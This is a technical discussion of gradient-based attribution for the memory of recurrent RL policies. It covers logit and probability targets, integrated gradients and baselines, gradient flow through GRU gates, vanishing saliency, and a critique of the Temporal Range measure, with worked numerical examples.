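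At any one step, the gradients of the two targets differ only by the factor 1/p_a, which is the same for every element, so both give the same ranking. This fits Lerma and Lucas's comparison of the two on an image classifier. In their illustration, the heat maps were almost identical for methods that use a single gradient, but differed for a method that adds up gradients over many points, where the factor varies.

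The log-probability also appears in the A2C loss, so its gradient is part of the signal that shaped the memory during training. Lerma and Lucas argue similarly that, for classifiers, the gradient of the correct class's probability accounts for an input's whole effect on the usual training loss, unlike the gradient of a single logit.

With a linear readout, a single logit never saturates, but it includes effects that cancel between actions. In state A, element 1 adds 1.9 to both the forward logit and the turning logit, so its effects cancel. Judged by the forward logit alone, it still looks like the largest contributor, ahead of element 2, which adds 1.8. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this problem on an image classifier by adding the same term to every logit. The term depended on a corner of the network's final feature grid. It left the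 class probabilities and the heat maps based on them unchanged, but strongly distorted the heat maps based on logits.

It is unclear which target works better in practice. Lerma and Lucas suggest logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that accumulate gradients along a path. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the opposite, with class-activation-mapping methods doing better with probabilities and path methods doing better with logits. Its results for plain gradients fluctuated. Both works compare single logits with probabilities in classifiers, so they don't show how well the margin would work.

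For an agent that always takes the most probable action, the natural choice is the margin over the runner-up. This margin cancels whatever the two logits share and does not saturate with a linear readout, and the agent changes its action exactly when its margin over some alternative falls below zero. However, the analyst has to choose which alternative to compare. If several actions are close, the analyst can compute a margin for each or differentiate the log-odds, log(p_a / (1 - p_a)). The gradient of the log-odds is w_a minus the average weight row of the other actions, weighted by their relative probabilities. It compares the chosen action with every other action and does not vanish when the policy is certain.

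### Deeper readouts

Many policies have further layers between the memory and the logits. The softmax formula still holds if the gradient of each logit replaces its weight row:

`∂p_a / ∂h = p_a * (∂l_a/∂h - sum over b of p_b * ∂l_b/∂h)`

The logit gradients now depend on the current memory, so the ranking can change from step to step even with two actions. The gradient therefore gives more information about a particular step than a list of output weights would. But logits and margins can now also saturate, because an intermediate layer may be in a flat part of its range.

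If the margin between two actions is 4 × tanh(3h), where h is a single memory element, the gradient is about 11 at h = 0.1 but only 0.21 at h = 0.9, where the tanh is nearly flat. Yet at h = 0.9 the element supplies the whole margin of 3.96, and zeroing it would leave the two actions tied. Using margins instead of probabilities avoids saturation in the softmax but not in earlier layers.

The planner of Xiao and colleagues has a very deep readout. Its 3,584-element GRU memory enters a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters, which produces the action logits. The researchers also tried replacing the model's usual output layer with a linear softmax classifier, and maze performance hardly changed. The path from the memory to the logits remained deep because the classifier took the model's output as its input.

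Automatic differentiation handles such a network. The procedure below follows the diagnostic pass that Xiao and colleagues used, adapted to score memory elements:

```
run the policy normally and save the memory h and the action a
copy h, and cut the copy off from all earlier steps
recompute the logits from the copy, with weights and inputs fixed
pick a target, such as l_a minus the runner-up's logit
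differentiate the target with respect to the copy
```

Cutting off the earlier steps limits the calculation to the current decision. The action has to be fixed in advance because the choice of the largest logit changes abruptly and so has no useful derivative. Xiao and colleagues differentiated the chosen action's logit with respect to the model's attention to parts of the image. Because they used a single logit, their maps may also highlight regions that raise all the actions' logits together.

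### Gradient times activation

Multiplying the gradient by the element's value combines how strongly the output responds to the element with how much of it is present. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use an investment example to explain how this differs from the gradient alone in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose capital after ten years equals 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient is larger for the second investment, because an extra dollar there adds $10 to the final capital rather than $1.05. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000.

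They call the two kinds of answer local and global attribution. A local attribution describes the effect of a tiny change, and a global attribution a feature's effect compared with a baseline, here an investment of zero. In state A, element 3 resembles the second investment, which has a high rate of return but very little money in it.

With a linear readout and the margin as the target, the product is the element's value times its margin weight, which is exactly the amount that zeroing the element removes from the margin. **For choices between actions, the product matches zeroing exactly only for the margin of a linear readout.** A single logit of a linear readout is also linear in the memory, but it does not determine the choice. For probabilities or a deeper readout, the product is a linear estimate from the slope at the current point, so it may differ from the actual effect of zeroing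 the element.

In state A, the product for element 2 predicts that zeroing the element lowers the probability by 0.25, but the true drop is 0.38. In state B, the predicted drop is 0.007 and the true drop is 0.045. Effects on the margin also add up. In state B, zeroing element 2 lowers the margin by 3.0, zeroing element 3 lowers it by 3.4, and zeroing both lowers it by 6.4. The same three changes lower the probability by 0.045, 0.067 and 0.596, so effects on the probability are not additive.

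Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this. For several gradient-based methods and for zeroing one feature at a time, the scores in every group of features add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model behaves linearly. A single number per feature cannot represent how features interact. In one test, they removed pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in the order each method ranked them. Removing the pixels with the largest individual effects first changed the model's output faster at the start. After about 20 removals, the ranking from integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path, produced the larger change.

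Computing a gradient is faster than zeroing one feature at a time because a single backward pass covers all the features. The difference hardly matters for the DRLViz agent, since zeroing every element at a given step only requires recomputing one small layer 128 times. But the gradient approximation saves much computation for a planner with 3,584 elements and a large model as its readout.

### Integrated gradients

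Integrated gradients deal with saturation by using gradients from an entire path instead of a single point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method for a network's inputs, but it works for memory elements too. The analyst chooses a baseline memory h', moves in a straight line from it to the actual memory h, and averages each element's gradient along the way. For a target F, the score of element i is

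`IG_i = (h_i - h'_i) * average over s from 0 to 1 of ∂F/∂h_i at the point h' + s * (h - h')`

With a zero baseline, the first factor is the element's activation and the second is its average gradient. The method is therefore one way to combine the two scores that Jaunet and colleagues considered displaying together.

Sundararajan and colleagues show why a path is needed with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient alone gives x no credit for the rise. Integrating the gradient along a path from x = 0 to x = 2 includes the sloped part and gives x a score of 1.

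The scores also satisfy completeness, which means they add up to F(h) - F(h'), the difference in the target between the actual memory and the baseline. This holds because the small changes along a path add up to the total change from one end to the other.

With a zero baseline, the four-element agent starts from a probability of 0.5. The table compares three scores for the probability of going forward. It omits element 1 because all its scores are zero.

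| Element | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients | Drop after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, state A | 0.252 | 0.374 | 0.382 |
| 3, state A | 0.028 | 0.042 | 0.030 |
| 4, state A | -0.056 | -0.083 | -0.049 |
| 2, state B | 0.0074 | 0.249 | 0.045 |
| 3, state B | 0.0084 | 0.282 | 0.067 |
| 4, state B | -0.0010 | -0.033 | -0.0008 |

The integrated gradients sum to 0.332 in state A and 0.4975 in state B, which are the action's probabilities minus 0.5. In state B, they give elements 2 and 3 substantial credit, although zeroing either one barely changes the probability. The results differ because integrated gradients divide up the difference in probability between the current memory and one in which every element is zero, while zeroing one element leaves the other in place.

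With two actions, a linear readout and a zero baseline, integrated gradients rank the elements in the same order as value times margin weight. Integrating along the path only converts contributions to the margin into contributions to the probability. The integration is more useful with a deeper readout. In the tanh example at h = 0.9, gradient times activation gives 0.19, while integrated gradients from zero recover the full margin of 3.96.

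In practice, a computer replaces the average with a sum over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a recurrent translation system. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in the target, and adding points if they don't. In state B, their summation formula gives a total of 0.460 with 20 points, 7% short of 0.4975, and 0.490 with 100 points.

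Saturation along the path can still affect the result. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) split the path for image classifiers into an early part, where the output was still rising, and a late part, where it had levelled off. The two parts gave quite different attributions, and the total attribution was closer to that of the late part. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) argues that gradients from the flat region carry little information about the decision, and looks for a path that concentrates on the region where the output changes. The four-element agent doesn't have this problem, because its gradients keep the same proportions all along the path, but a policy with a deep readout might.

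Completeness alone doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole change in output to the first number. The Shapley-Shubik method, which changes the inputs one after another and averages over all orders, assigns half to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

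Several proofs show that certain sets of axioms single out integrated gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still rests on assumptions.

### The choice of baseline

A baseline is the alternative memory that the analyst compares with the current one. The usual choice is zero, which Sundararajan and colleagues defend for text models by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small norms. Their argument resembles the regularization argument for activation norms and has the same weakness.

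They also recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has a score near zero. A policy's probabilities add up to 1, so they can't all be near zero, and the closest equivalent is a memory that favours no action. A memory of zero may not meet that condition. In the earlier T-Maze example, where the margin of left over right was 4h - 2, the biases give right a probability of 0.88 when the memory is zero. The memory element stayed at 0 after a "right" cue, so with a zero baseline it gets no credit in an episode with that cue. With a baseline of 0.9, its value after a "left" cue, it gets -3.6, which is the entire change in the margin from 1.6 to -2.

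Changing the baseline can change which element contributes most. Suppose an analyst explains state A of the four-element agent with state B as the baseline. The contributions to the margin are 3 × (0.60 - 1.00) = -1.2 for element 2 and 4 × (0.05 - 0.85) = -3.2 for element 3. The other two elements contribute nothing because their values are the same in both states. Element 2 contributed most relative to zero, but element 3 best explains why the agent is less certain in A than in B.

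An average memory is another candidate, though the policy may never enter such a state. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises this problem for models of dynamical systems, where it is unclear what a "null" state would be. The same problem applies to a GRU memory, where an element that is -0.8 before the agent picks up an item and 0.8 afterwards may have an average near zero, which corresponds to neither situation. A vector of zeros can be equally artificial. Even if the DRLViz agent starts each episode with an empty memory, it updates that memory before its first action, so the action layer may never receive all zeros.

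Experiments on other networks show that the effect of the baseline varies. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 photographs with a measure of attribution quality called DiffID. The method scored 0.156 with a black baseline image, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found that the baseline had only a weak effect in a text model and judged zero the most reliable choice. Neither result shows which baseline suits the memory of a recurrent policy.

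An explicit baseline solves one problem with gradient times activation, which is that the result depends on where an element's zero lies. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), which extends integrated gradients to neurons inside a network, notes that the scores stay the same if someone shifts or stretches a variable and its baseline together and adjusts the network to compensate.

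Analysts who don't want to rely on one baseline can average over many. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several methods that do this, including Expected Gradients, which draws baselines at random, typically from the data. For a recurrent policy, the baselines could be memory vectors the policy reached in recorded episodes. For the margin of a linear readout, averaging over these baselines gives the same scores as using their mean as the baseline, because each score is the margin weight times the difference from the baseline. The results can differ for probabilities and deeper readouts, because the gradients along the path may vary from one baseline to another.

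## Tracing a choice back to earlier memory

The gradient with respect to h_t shows which memory elements matter when the agent makes a choice. An analyst may also want to know how that choice depends on the memory 10 or 200 steps earlier, such as when the agent picked up the red armor. The chain rule extends the gradient to any earlier step.

### A product of Jacobians

A small change in h_(t-1) changes h_t, which in turn changes the action probabilities. The Jacobian J_t holds the derivatives of h_t with respect to h_(t-1). In the DRLViz agent it has 128 rows and 128 columns, and the entry in row i and column j gives the change in element i per unit of change in element j one step earlier. If F is the target at step t, such as the logit margin, then

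`∂F/∂h_(t-k) = ∂F/∂h_t * J_t * J_(t-1) * ... * J_(t-k+1)`

with one Jacobian for each of the k steps. A computer doesn't have to multiply the matrices together. It starts from the gradient at step t, treated as a row of 128 numbers, and works backwards:

```
g_t = ∂F/∂h_t
for s = t down to 2:
    g_(s-1) = g_s * J_s
```

A single backward pass therefore gives the gradient for every earlier step. The calculation holds the recorded images fixed, so it leaves out any effect a changed memory would have by sending the agent somewhere else.

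Repeated multiplication makes the result very sensitive to the size of each factor. With a single memory element and a factor of 0.9 per step, about 0.5% of the gradient is left after 50 steps. With a factor of 1.1, the gradient grows 117-fold. These are the vanishing and exploding gradients that make recurrent networks hard to train. With many memory elements, each factor is a Jacobian matrix. If every Jacobian shrinks all vectors to at most 0.9 of their length, the gradient must vanish. If the Jacobians can lengthen some vectors, the gradient may explode, but it doesn't have to, because successive Jacobians may stretch different directions.

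### What a GRU's gates let through

In a GRU, the old memory affects the new one in three ways. If c_i is the candidate value for element i, the Jacobian entry is

```
∂h_(t,i)/∂h_(t-1,j) =   (1 - z_i) if i = j, otherwise 0
                      + (c_i - h_(t-1,i)) * ∂z_i/∂h_(t-1,j)
                      + z_i * ∂c_i/∂h_(t-1,j)
```

The top line is the direct path, along which an element keeps part of its old value. The other two lines appear because the old memory also helps set the gate and the candidate.

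Along the direct path alone, each step multiplies the gradient by 1 - z. If the gate z stays at 0.02 for 50 steps, 36% of the gradient remains, compared with about 0.0014% if it stays at 0.2.

The gate term can change these figures considerably. Suppose an element's old value is 0.9, its candidate is -0.5 and its gate is 0.02, and the old value feeds the gate with a weight of 2. The slope of the gate is z(1 - z), or 0.0196, so the gate term is -1.4 × 0.0196 × 2 = -0.055. Leaving the candidate term aside, the factor for that step falls from 0.98 to 0.925. With a weight of -2, it rises to 1.035 and the gradient grows.

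Some newer designs have only the direct path. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* explains that in the minGRU, neither the gate nor the candidate depends on the old memory, so the factor is exactly 1 - z and no element affects any other. An analyst could then compute the whole Jacobian product from the recorded gates.

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, measured how often gates are saturated (below 0.1 or above 0.9) in networks that predict the next character of a text. Several of the LSTM's forget gates, which multiply the old content of a cell, stayed above 0.9 almost all the time, so those cells held their content for very long periods. In the first layer of a three-layer GRU, the update gates were rarely below 0.1, and that layer barely used its previous memory. Cells can also change roles. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers'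 reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) describes some cells that act as memory for much of the time and a few whose gates are saturated for a growing share of the time.

A saturation threshold of 0.1 is too coarse for judging how far back a gradient reaches. GRU gates at 0.09 and 0.01 both count as saturated, but after 50 steps the direct path keeps 0.009 of the gradient with the gate at 0.09 and 0.61 with the gate at 0.01.

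### Flags that outlast their gradients

A stored flag can have a large gradient while the observation that set it has almost none. Suppose x is 1 when the green armor is in view and 0 when it isn't, and the candidate for one memory element is tanh(6x - 3). The agent sees the armor, the gate opens fully, and the element takes the value tanh(3) = 0.995. The gate then stays at 0.02 for 50 steps before the agent makes a choice in which this element has a margin weight of 3.

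Along the direct path, the derivative of the margin with respect to the newly stored flag is 3 × 0.364 = 1.09. Multiplying this by 6 and by the slope of tanh at 3, which is about 0.01, gives a derivative with respect to x of 0.065. But if the armor had not been in view, the candidate would have been -0.995 and the margin would have been 2.17 lower, so the gradient understates the observation's effect by a factor of about 34. Integrated gradients from x = 0 to x = 1 would recover the full 2.17.

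A gradient can also vanish when the network stores a flag indefinitely. Consider an element without a gate that follows h_t = tanh(2 × h_(t-1)). It settles at 0.96 or -0.96, depending on its starting sign, and stays there. Near either value, each step reduces a small change to 0.17 of its size, so the gradient over ten steps is about 0.00000002. A change large enough to push the element past zero, however, makes it settle permanently at the opposite value. The gradient is tiny because the memory is robust to small changes. A GRU element can behave the same way if its candidate value depends strongly on its own old value.

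Trained policies may well work this way. Li and colleagues found that the hidden state soon returned to its usual loop after a disturbance, which implies that many small changes to the memory fade. In any direction where the memory recovers like this, the gradient with respect to earlier memory will be small, even if the agent relies heavily on the pattern. A gradient near zero therefore can't show that an earlier memory was irrelevant.

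### Vanishing saliency

The best-known evidence that this matters in practice comes from classifiers. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) generated sequences of random noise, each with 100 steps and 100 features per step. They then added 1 to a block of features in one class and subtracted 1 in the other. A network classified each sequence after processing all of it. Because the researchers knew where the block was, they could check whether the saliency map (the size of the output's gradient with respect to each input value) highlighted it. They scored the overlap from 0 to 1.

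| Network | Early block: accuracy, overlap | Middle block: accuracy, overlap | Late block: accuracy, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

The result for the early block is little evidence about saliency, because the plain LSTM performed close to chance and may not have used the block. The middle block is more informative because the LSTM classified almost every sequence correctly, so it must have used the block, yet the saliency map did not highlight it. The researchers' remedy, input-cell attention, gives the network a weighted mixture of all inputs so far at each step, so the gradient has a short path to early inputs.

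The overlap score compares the map with the absolute values of the whole sequence, including noise, so even a perfect map of the block would score well below 1. Long chains of Jacobians can't explain all the low scores either. Ismail and colleagues also tested LSTMs that pool the hidden states of all steps before classifying, which gives each step a short route to the output. These networks were at least 99.9% accurate, but their overlaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.067.

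A test on brain scans gives stronger evidence. The networks had to identify which task a person was doing from a recording of the task followed by a rest period. A network trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, but more than 70% of the LSTM's top 10% of features by saliency came from that period. Removing those features lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the features ranked highest in the attention network's map lowered it by 6%. The LSTM was therefore relying on earlier information that was ranked too low by its own gradients.

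The theoretical explanation in the paper is less convincing. Ismail and colleagues approximate the LSTM's step-to-step derivative as

`∂h_t/∂h_(t-1) ≈ o_t * (1 - tanh(cell_t)^2) * f_t`

where f_t is the forget gate and o_t the output gate, which controls how much of the cell the network exposes. Multiplying this over many steps applies all three factors at every step. But the cell carries its content forward separately, and along that route only the forget gate applies each time. The output gate and the slope of the tanh apply once, when the network reads the cell. With f = 0.98, o = 0.9 and a cell value of 1, the approximation leaves about 3 × 10^-22 of the gradient after 50 steps, while the route through the cell leaves 0.14. Saliency can vanish in an LSTM, but how fast depends mainly on the forget gates, and the cells that Karpathy and colleagues found would lose little over such a stretch.

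More recently, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) found a very different pattern in reinforcement-learning agents. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, they trained agents with seven kinds of memory, including a standard GRU, on ten games, each with a fully observable version and one that hides part of the state. They computed the gradient of the agent's Q values, its estimates of future reward for each action, with respect to every earlier screen. To get each screen's share of the influence, they divided the size of its gradient by the total for the episode, then averaged the shares over many episodes. They call the result recall density, and also define a version for action probabilities.

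In all the fully observable games, and for all the memory types, the influence was spread over the whole episode. Nearly all of it should have fallen in the last third, because the current screen contains everything the agent needs. Wang and colleagues call this spread value smearing, and they show that unusual events can contaminate the memory and disturb the agent's behaviour much later.

Gradients in recurrent networks therefore don't always favour the last few steps. But the shares always add up to 1, so they don't show whether the early gradients are large or all the gradients are small. Q values also have the same weakness as single logits, because an old screen that raises every Q value equally has a large gradient but no effect on the choice.

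### Training gradients and attribution gradients

Jaunet and colleagues cite the visual tool RNNbow as a precedent for gradients of action probabilities with respect to the hidden state. But RNNbow differentiates the training loss at one step with respect to the recurrent weights, the matrix that connects the old memory to the new. It then splits that gradient by how many steps back each part arises and draws the parts as a stacked bar chart. Cashman, Patterson and colleagues (*RNNbow*, 2018) built the tool to show whether a network is learning long-range dependencies.

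The demonstration uses a network with 100 hidden units that learns to write C code one character at a time. Early in training, most of the gradient came from the last two or three characters. Later, more of it came from further back. The tool shows at most five steps and averages over all the hidden units, so a user couldn't rank memory elements with it. Cashman and colleagues mention that they could have computed gradients between hidden states, which might show how the units keep track of memory.

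Besides being averaged, a training gradient depends on the outcome. In the A2C loss, the gradient of the policy term is proportional to the gap between the return and the value estimate. If the two are equal, this term gives no training gradient, even when one memory element determined which way the agent turned. An explanation of the choice should therefore use the gradient of the margin or the probability, without scaling it by that gap.

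The distinction is also relevant to why Jaunet and colleagues preferred norms. They wanted to cover whole episodes, and they also pointed to a cell that Karpathy and colleagues had found in an LSTM trained on text. The cell switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for a quotation of about 230 characters. Training had unrolled the network for only 100 steps, so no gradient had linked the end of a quotation that long to its beginning. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first learned to track shorter quotations and then generalized to longer ones.

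This limit arises because people train recurrent networks on long sequences cut into windows, which saves memory and time. The hidden state passes from one window to the next, but the gradient stops at the boundary. The DRLViz agent updates its weights every 128 steps, so its training gradients presumably reach back 128 steps at most.

Nothing forces an analyst to keep the cut. After training, the weights are fixed, and the same chain rule applies across the whole episode:

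```
replay the recorded images from step 1 to step t
let the memory flow on without cutting it between windows
pick a target at step t, such as the logit margin
differentiate the target with respect to every earlier memory
```

For a GRU with 128 elements, this takes little time or storage. If the flag for the green armor has been in memory for 300 steps, the backward pass can reach the step when the agent set it. Whether the gradient is still large at that step depends on the trained network's gates and saturation, not on the length of the training window.

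The quotation cell is thus a good reason to compute gradients over more than the training window, but not to stop using them. It also supports looking at activations, since Karpathy and colleagues found it by colouring text according to each cell's value. But they recognized it by when it switched on and off, and a ranking by total activation would not show that timing.

### Temporal Range

Tracing every choice back through an episode produces a large number of gradients. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, condense them into one number that is meant to express how many steps back a policy looks. For a sequence of T steps, let x_t be the observation at step t and y_s the policy's output, such as its logits, at step s. Then

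```
w_t   = average over s from t+1 to T of ‖∂y_s/∂x_t‖
range = (sum over t of w_t * (T - t)) / (sum over t of w_t)
```

where the double bars stand for the size of a Jacobian, usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The weight w_t expresses how strongly observation t affects later outputs, and T - t is its distance from the end of the sequence. The range is the average distance, with more influential observations counting for more. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant doesn't change it.

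The paper derives this average from a few axioms for linear networks. One is that a network whose output depends only on the input k steps back should have a range of exactly k. But the axioms concern a single output at the end of the sequence, so they don't cover averaging over outputs at different steps.

The researchers trained four kinds of recurrent policy: a GRU, an LSTM, Long Expressive Memory (LEM), and LinOSS. LEM keeps gradients stable over long sequences, and LinOSS is a linear state-space model. In CartPole, the policy balances a pole on a cart and needs little memory. A "stateless" version hides the positions, and a noisy version also corrupts the observations. In Repeat First, the policy must output a value from early in the episode. In Copy-k, it must output the observation from exactly k steps ago, so the true lag is known.

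They checked the range with window tests. At every step, they rebuilt the hidden state from only the last m observations, with m = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and recorded the return. Each cell of the table gives the measured range, followed by the window with the highest return.

| Task | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9.9, 4 | 1.9, 1 | 9.6, 1 | 12.4, 64 |
| Stateless CartPole | 12.5, 8 | 4.4, 8 | 13.7, 16 | 12.5, 16 |
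| Noisy Stateless CartPole | 12.3, 16 | 9.8, 16 | 15.3, 16 | 14.2, 8 |
| Repeat First | 17.8, 1 | 3.7, 8 | 12.5, 16 | 21.2, 16 |
| Copy, k = 1 | 10.6, 4 | 8.4, 2 | 12.3, 2 | 11.1, 4 |
| Copy, k = 3 | 12.1, 16 | 7.9, 8 | 17.3, 4 | 13.3, 4 |
| Copy, k = 5 | 15.1, 8 | 10.5, 8 | 17.3, 8 | 14.7, 8 |
| Copy, k = 10 | 16.6, 16 | 12.2, 16 | 15.9, 16 | 16.7, 16 |

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that the range stays small in fully observed control, grows with the true lag in Copy-k, and matches the shortest window a policy needs. The GRU's results on the three CartPole tasks fit these conclusions reasonably well. The other policies have a range of about 10 or more on ordinary CartPole, although LEM did best with a four-step window and the LSTM with a one-step window.

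In Copy-k, the range tends to rise with k but is a poor estimate of it. At k = 1, the average error was 9.65 steps for LEM and 7.40 for the GRU. At k = 10, the errors were 6.63 and 2.28. The window tests were more accurate. Copying the previous observation requires a window of two, and the GRU did best with that window, although its range of 8.4 implied a window of ten.

Some of this error may come from the policies themselves. The LSTM scored between 0.33 and 0.44 out of 1 on all four copy tasks, so there is no reason to expect its choices to depend on the input from exactly k steps earlier. But the GRU and LEM both scored about 0.98 at k = 1 and still had large errors.

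A further test looks more favourable. The researchers measured the range on small LEM policies, then ran larger ones with windows slightly longer than that range. The larger policies did at least as well as with continuously running memory, and on two of three tasks their scores rose sharply, for example from 0.56 to 0.98 on Copy-10. Halving the windows lowered the scores. But the drop to 0.05 on Copy-10 would have happened whatever the measured range, because the nine-observation window excludes the observation from ten steps ago that the task requires. On Copy-3, the halved window holds seven observations, more than the task needs, and the score fell only from 0.97 to 0.84.

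### Why a perfect policy gets the wrong range

Much of the error at small k probably comes from the formula. The paper's appendix shows that a perfect Copy-k policy has a range of exactly k, but only by setting every output before the last to zero, whereas the policies in the experiments act at every step.

Suppose instead that a policy copies perfectly throughout. Observation t then affects only the output at step t + k, with a Jacobian of some fixed size u. Averaging over the T - t later outputs gives w_t = u/(T - t), for every t up to T - k. Multiplying by the distance T - t cancels the division, so each of these T - k observations adds u to the numerator. The range is therefore

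`range = (T - k) / (1/k + 1/(k+1) + ... + 1/(T-1))`

For T = 11 and k = 1, the formula gives 10/2.93 = 3.4, even though the policy uses information from only one step back. The formula measures the distance to the end of the sequence, but the influence ends at step t + k, which is usually much earlier.

The paper lists a value of 32 among its settings for the Jacobian calculation but doesn't explain it further. If that value is T, a perfect policy would have the ranges in the second column below.

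| k | Perfect policy, T = 32 | GRU | LEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 12.2 | 16.6 |

The GRU's 8.4 at k = 1 is then close to what the formula gives for a policy that makes no mistakes. Another result supports the guess about T. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also used the largest Jacobian instead of the average, and found that most ranges fell between 15 and 18. With the largest Jacobian, a perfect Copy-1 policy gives every observation the same weight, so its range is the average of the distances from 1 to 31, which is 16. The four policies had ranges between 15.5 and 16.0 on that task.

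The formula also omits the effect of each observation on the action at the same step, because the average for w_t starts at step t + 1. A CartPole policy could get 99% of its sensitivity from the current observation and still have a range of 10, if the remaining 1% were spread over the past. This omission may partly explain the large ranges on CartPole.

Both problems disappear if one measures the distance between each observation and the output that it affects, and includes a distance of zero:

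`corrected range = sum of ‖∂y_s/∂x_t‖ * (s - t) / sum of ‖∂y_s/∂x_t‖`

where both sums run over all pairs with t ≤ s. For a perfect Copy-k policy, every nonzero term has s - t = k, so the result is k for any T.

### From observations to memory elements

The same idea works for a memory element. For the choice at step t, let m_t be the logit margin, and measure how its gradient with respect to element i changes as one goes back:

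`range_i = sum over k of k * |∂m_t/∂h_(t-k,i)| / sum over k of |∂m_t/∂h_(t-k,i)|`

where k runs from 0 to the start of the episode. Unlike the activation norm and gradient saliency, this range doesn't depend on the element's unit, because rescaling the element changes all its gradients by the same factor.

The range for memory means something different from the range for observations. Each observation brings in something new, whereas h_(t-1) largely determines h_t, so a flag that the agent holds for 50 steps appears in the sum 50 times. Along the direct path, with a constant gate z and a long history, the range is (1 - z)/z, which gives 49 steps for a gate of 0.02 and 4 steps for a gate of 0.2. The range describes how long a small change to a memory element would keep affecting the choice, but not when the agent stored the information.

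To find that out, one can expand the GRU update. If the memory starts at zero, the present value of an element is exactly a sum of everything the agent has written to it, with each entry reduced by the gates that came afterwards:

`h_(t,i) = sum over s of z_(s,i) * c_(s,i) * (product of 1 - z_(r,i) for r from s+1 to t)`

Multiplying each term by the element's margin weight gives the part of the element's contribution to the margin that the agent wrote at each step. In the green-armor example, if the candidates are zero after the armor goes out of view, the value after 50 steps is 0.36, and all of it comes from the step when the agent saw the armor. The flat slope of the tanh doesn't matter because the calculation uses the candidate's value.

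This method can't trace information that the memory keeps copying into itself. If the old flag feeds into the candidate and keeps it at 0.995, the flag also stays at 0.995, but after 50 steps the method attributes only 36% of the flag to the original sighting and the rest to later writes. The backward gradient does include the path through the candidate, although saturation may weaken it there.

An average over time can also hide a rare but decisive memory. Suppose 90% of a choice's sensitivity comes from one step back and 10% from 200 steps back, when the agent picked up the red armor. The corrected range is 20.9 steps, but a window of 22 steps would leave out the pickup. Plotting the influence at each distance and then running a window test on the recorded episode is safer. The test sets the memory to zero m steps before the choice, replays the last m images and checks whether the agent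 still picks the same action. In this example, the action probabilities might barely change as m grows from 20 to 150, then shift once the window includes the pickup.

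## Scoring a whole episode instead of one choice

Jaunet and colleagues preferred activations because they wanted to study whole episodes, but gradients can cover a whole episode too. Computing one for every memory element at every step gives a table of the same shape as the DRLViz heat map. The harder part is turning each row into a single score:

```
G_(i,t) = ∂F_t / ∂h_(t,i)
score_i = sum over t of |G_(i,t)|
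```

F_t is the target at step t, such as the probability of the action taken or its margin over the runner-up. The ranking can depend heavily on which target the analyst chooses, how they treat signs and which steps they include.

### Hesitant steps dominate summed probabilities

If the target is the probability, the steps where the policy was uncertain contribute most to the sum. With two actions, the factor p(1 - p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so one step at p = 0.5 contributes about as much as 25 steps at p = 0.99. In an episode with 480 steps at p = 0.99 and 20 at p = 0.5, the 20 uncertain steps contribute just over half of the total.

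The ranking of elements stays the same with two actions and a linear readout, but it can change with more actions. Suppose the agent goes forward with probability 0.99 at the 480 confident steps, and left has the remaining 0.01. At the 20 hesitant steps, it is in a dead end and turns left, with left and right each at about 0.5.

| Element | Weights for forward, left, right | Summed probability gradient | Summed margin gradient |
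|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 0 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 2, 0, 0 | 9.5 | 960 |

Element A ranks first by probability even though it matters only in the dead end. By margin, B scores 24 times as high as A. The probability ranking is right for finding where a small change to the memory would shift the action probabilities most, but it is a poor guide to what the agent's choices relied on over the episode. An analyst can use the ambiguity timeline in DRLViz to look for hesitant steps, although with five actions that measure can only vary between 0.84 and 1, assuming it uses the population variance.

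Summed margins have their own weakness. With a linear readout, they only count how often each pair of actions competed, and the memory's values don't enter at all. Multiplying each gradient by the element's value at that step fixes this. With two actions, the result is simply the activation norm times a fixed weight:

`sum over t of |v_i * h_(t,i)| = |v_i| * ACTIVATION_i`

where v_i is the element's margin weight. This corrects the norm for elements with large values but no effect, and for small elements with large weights.

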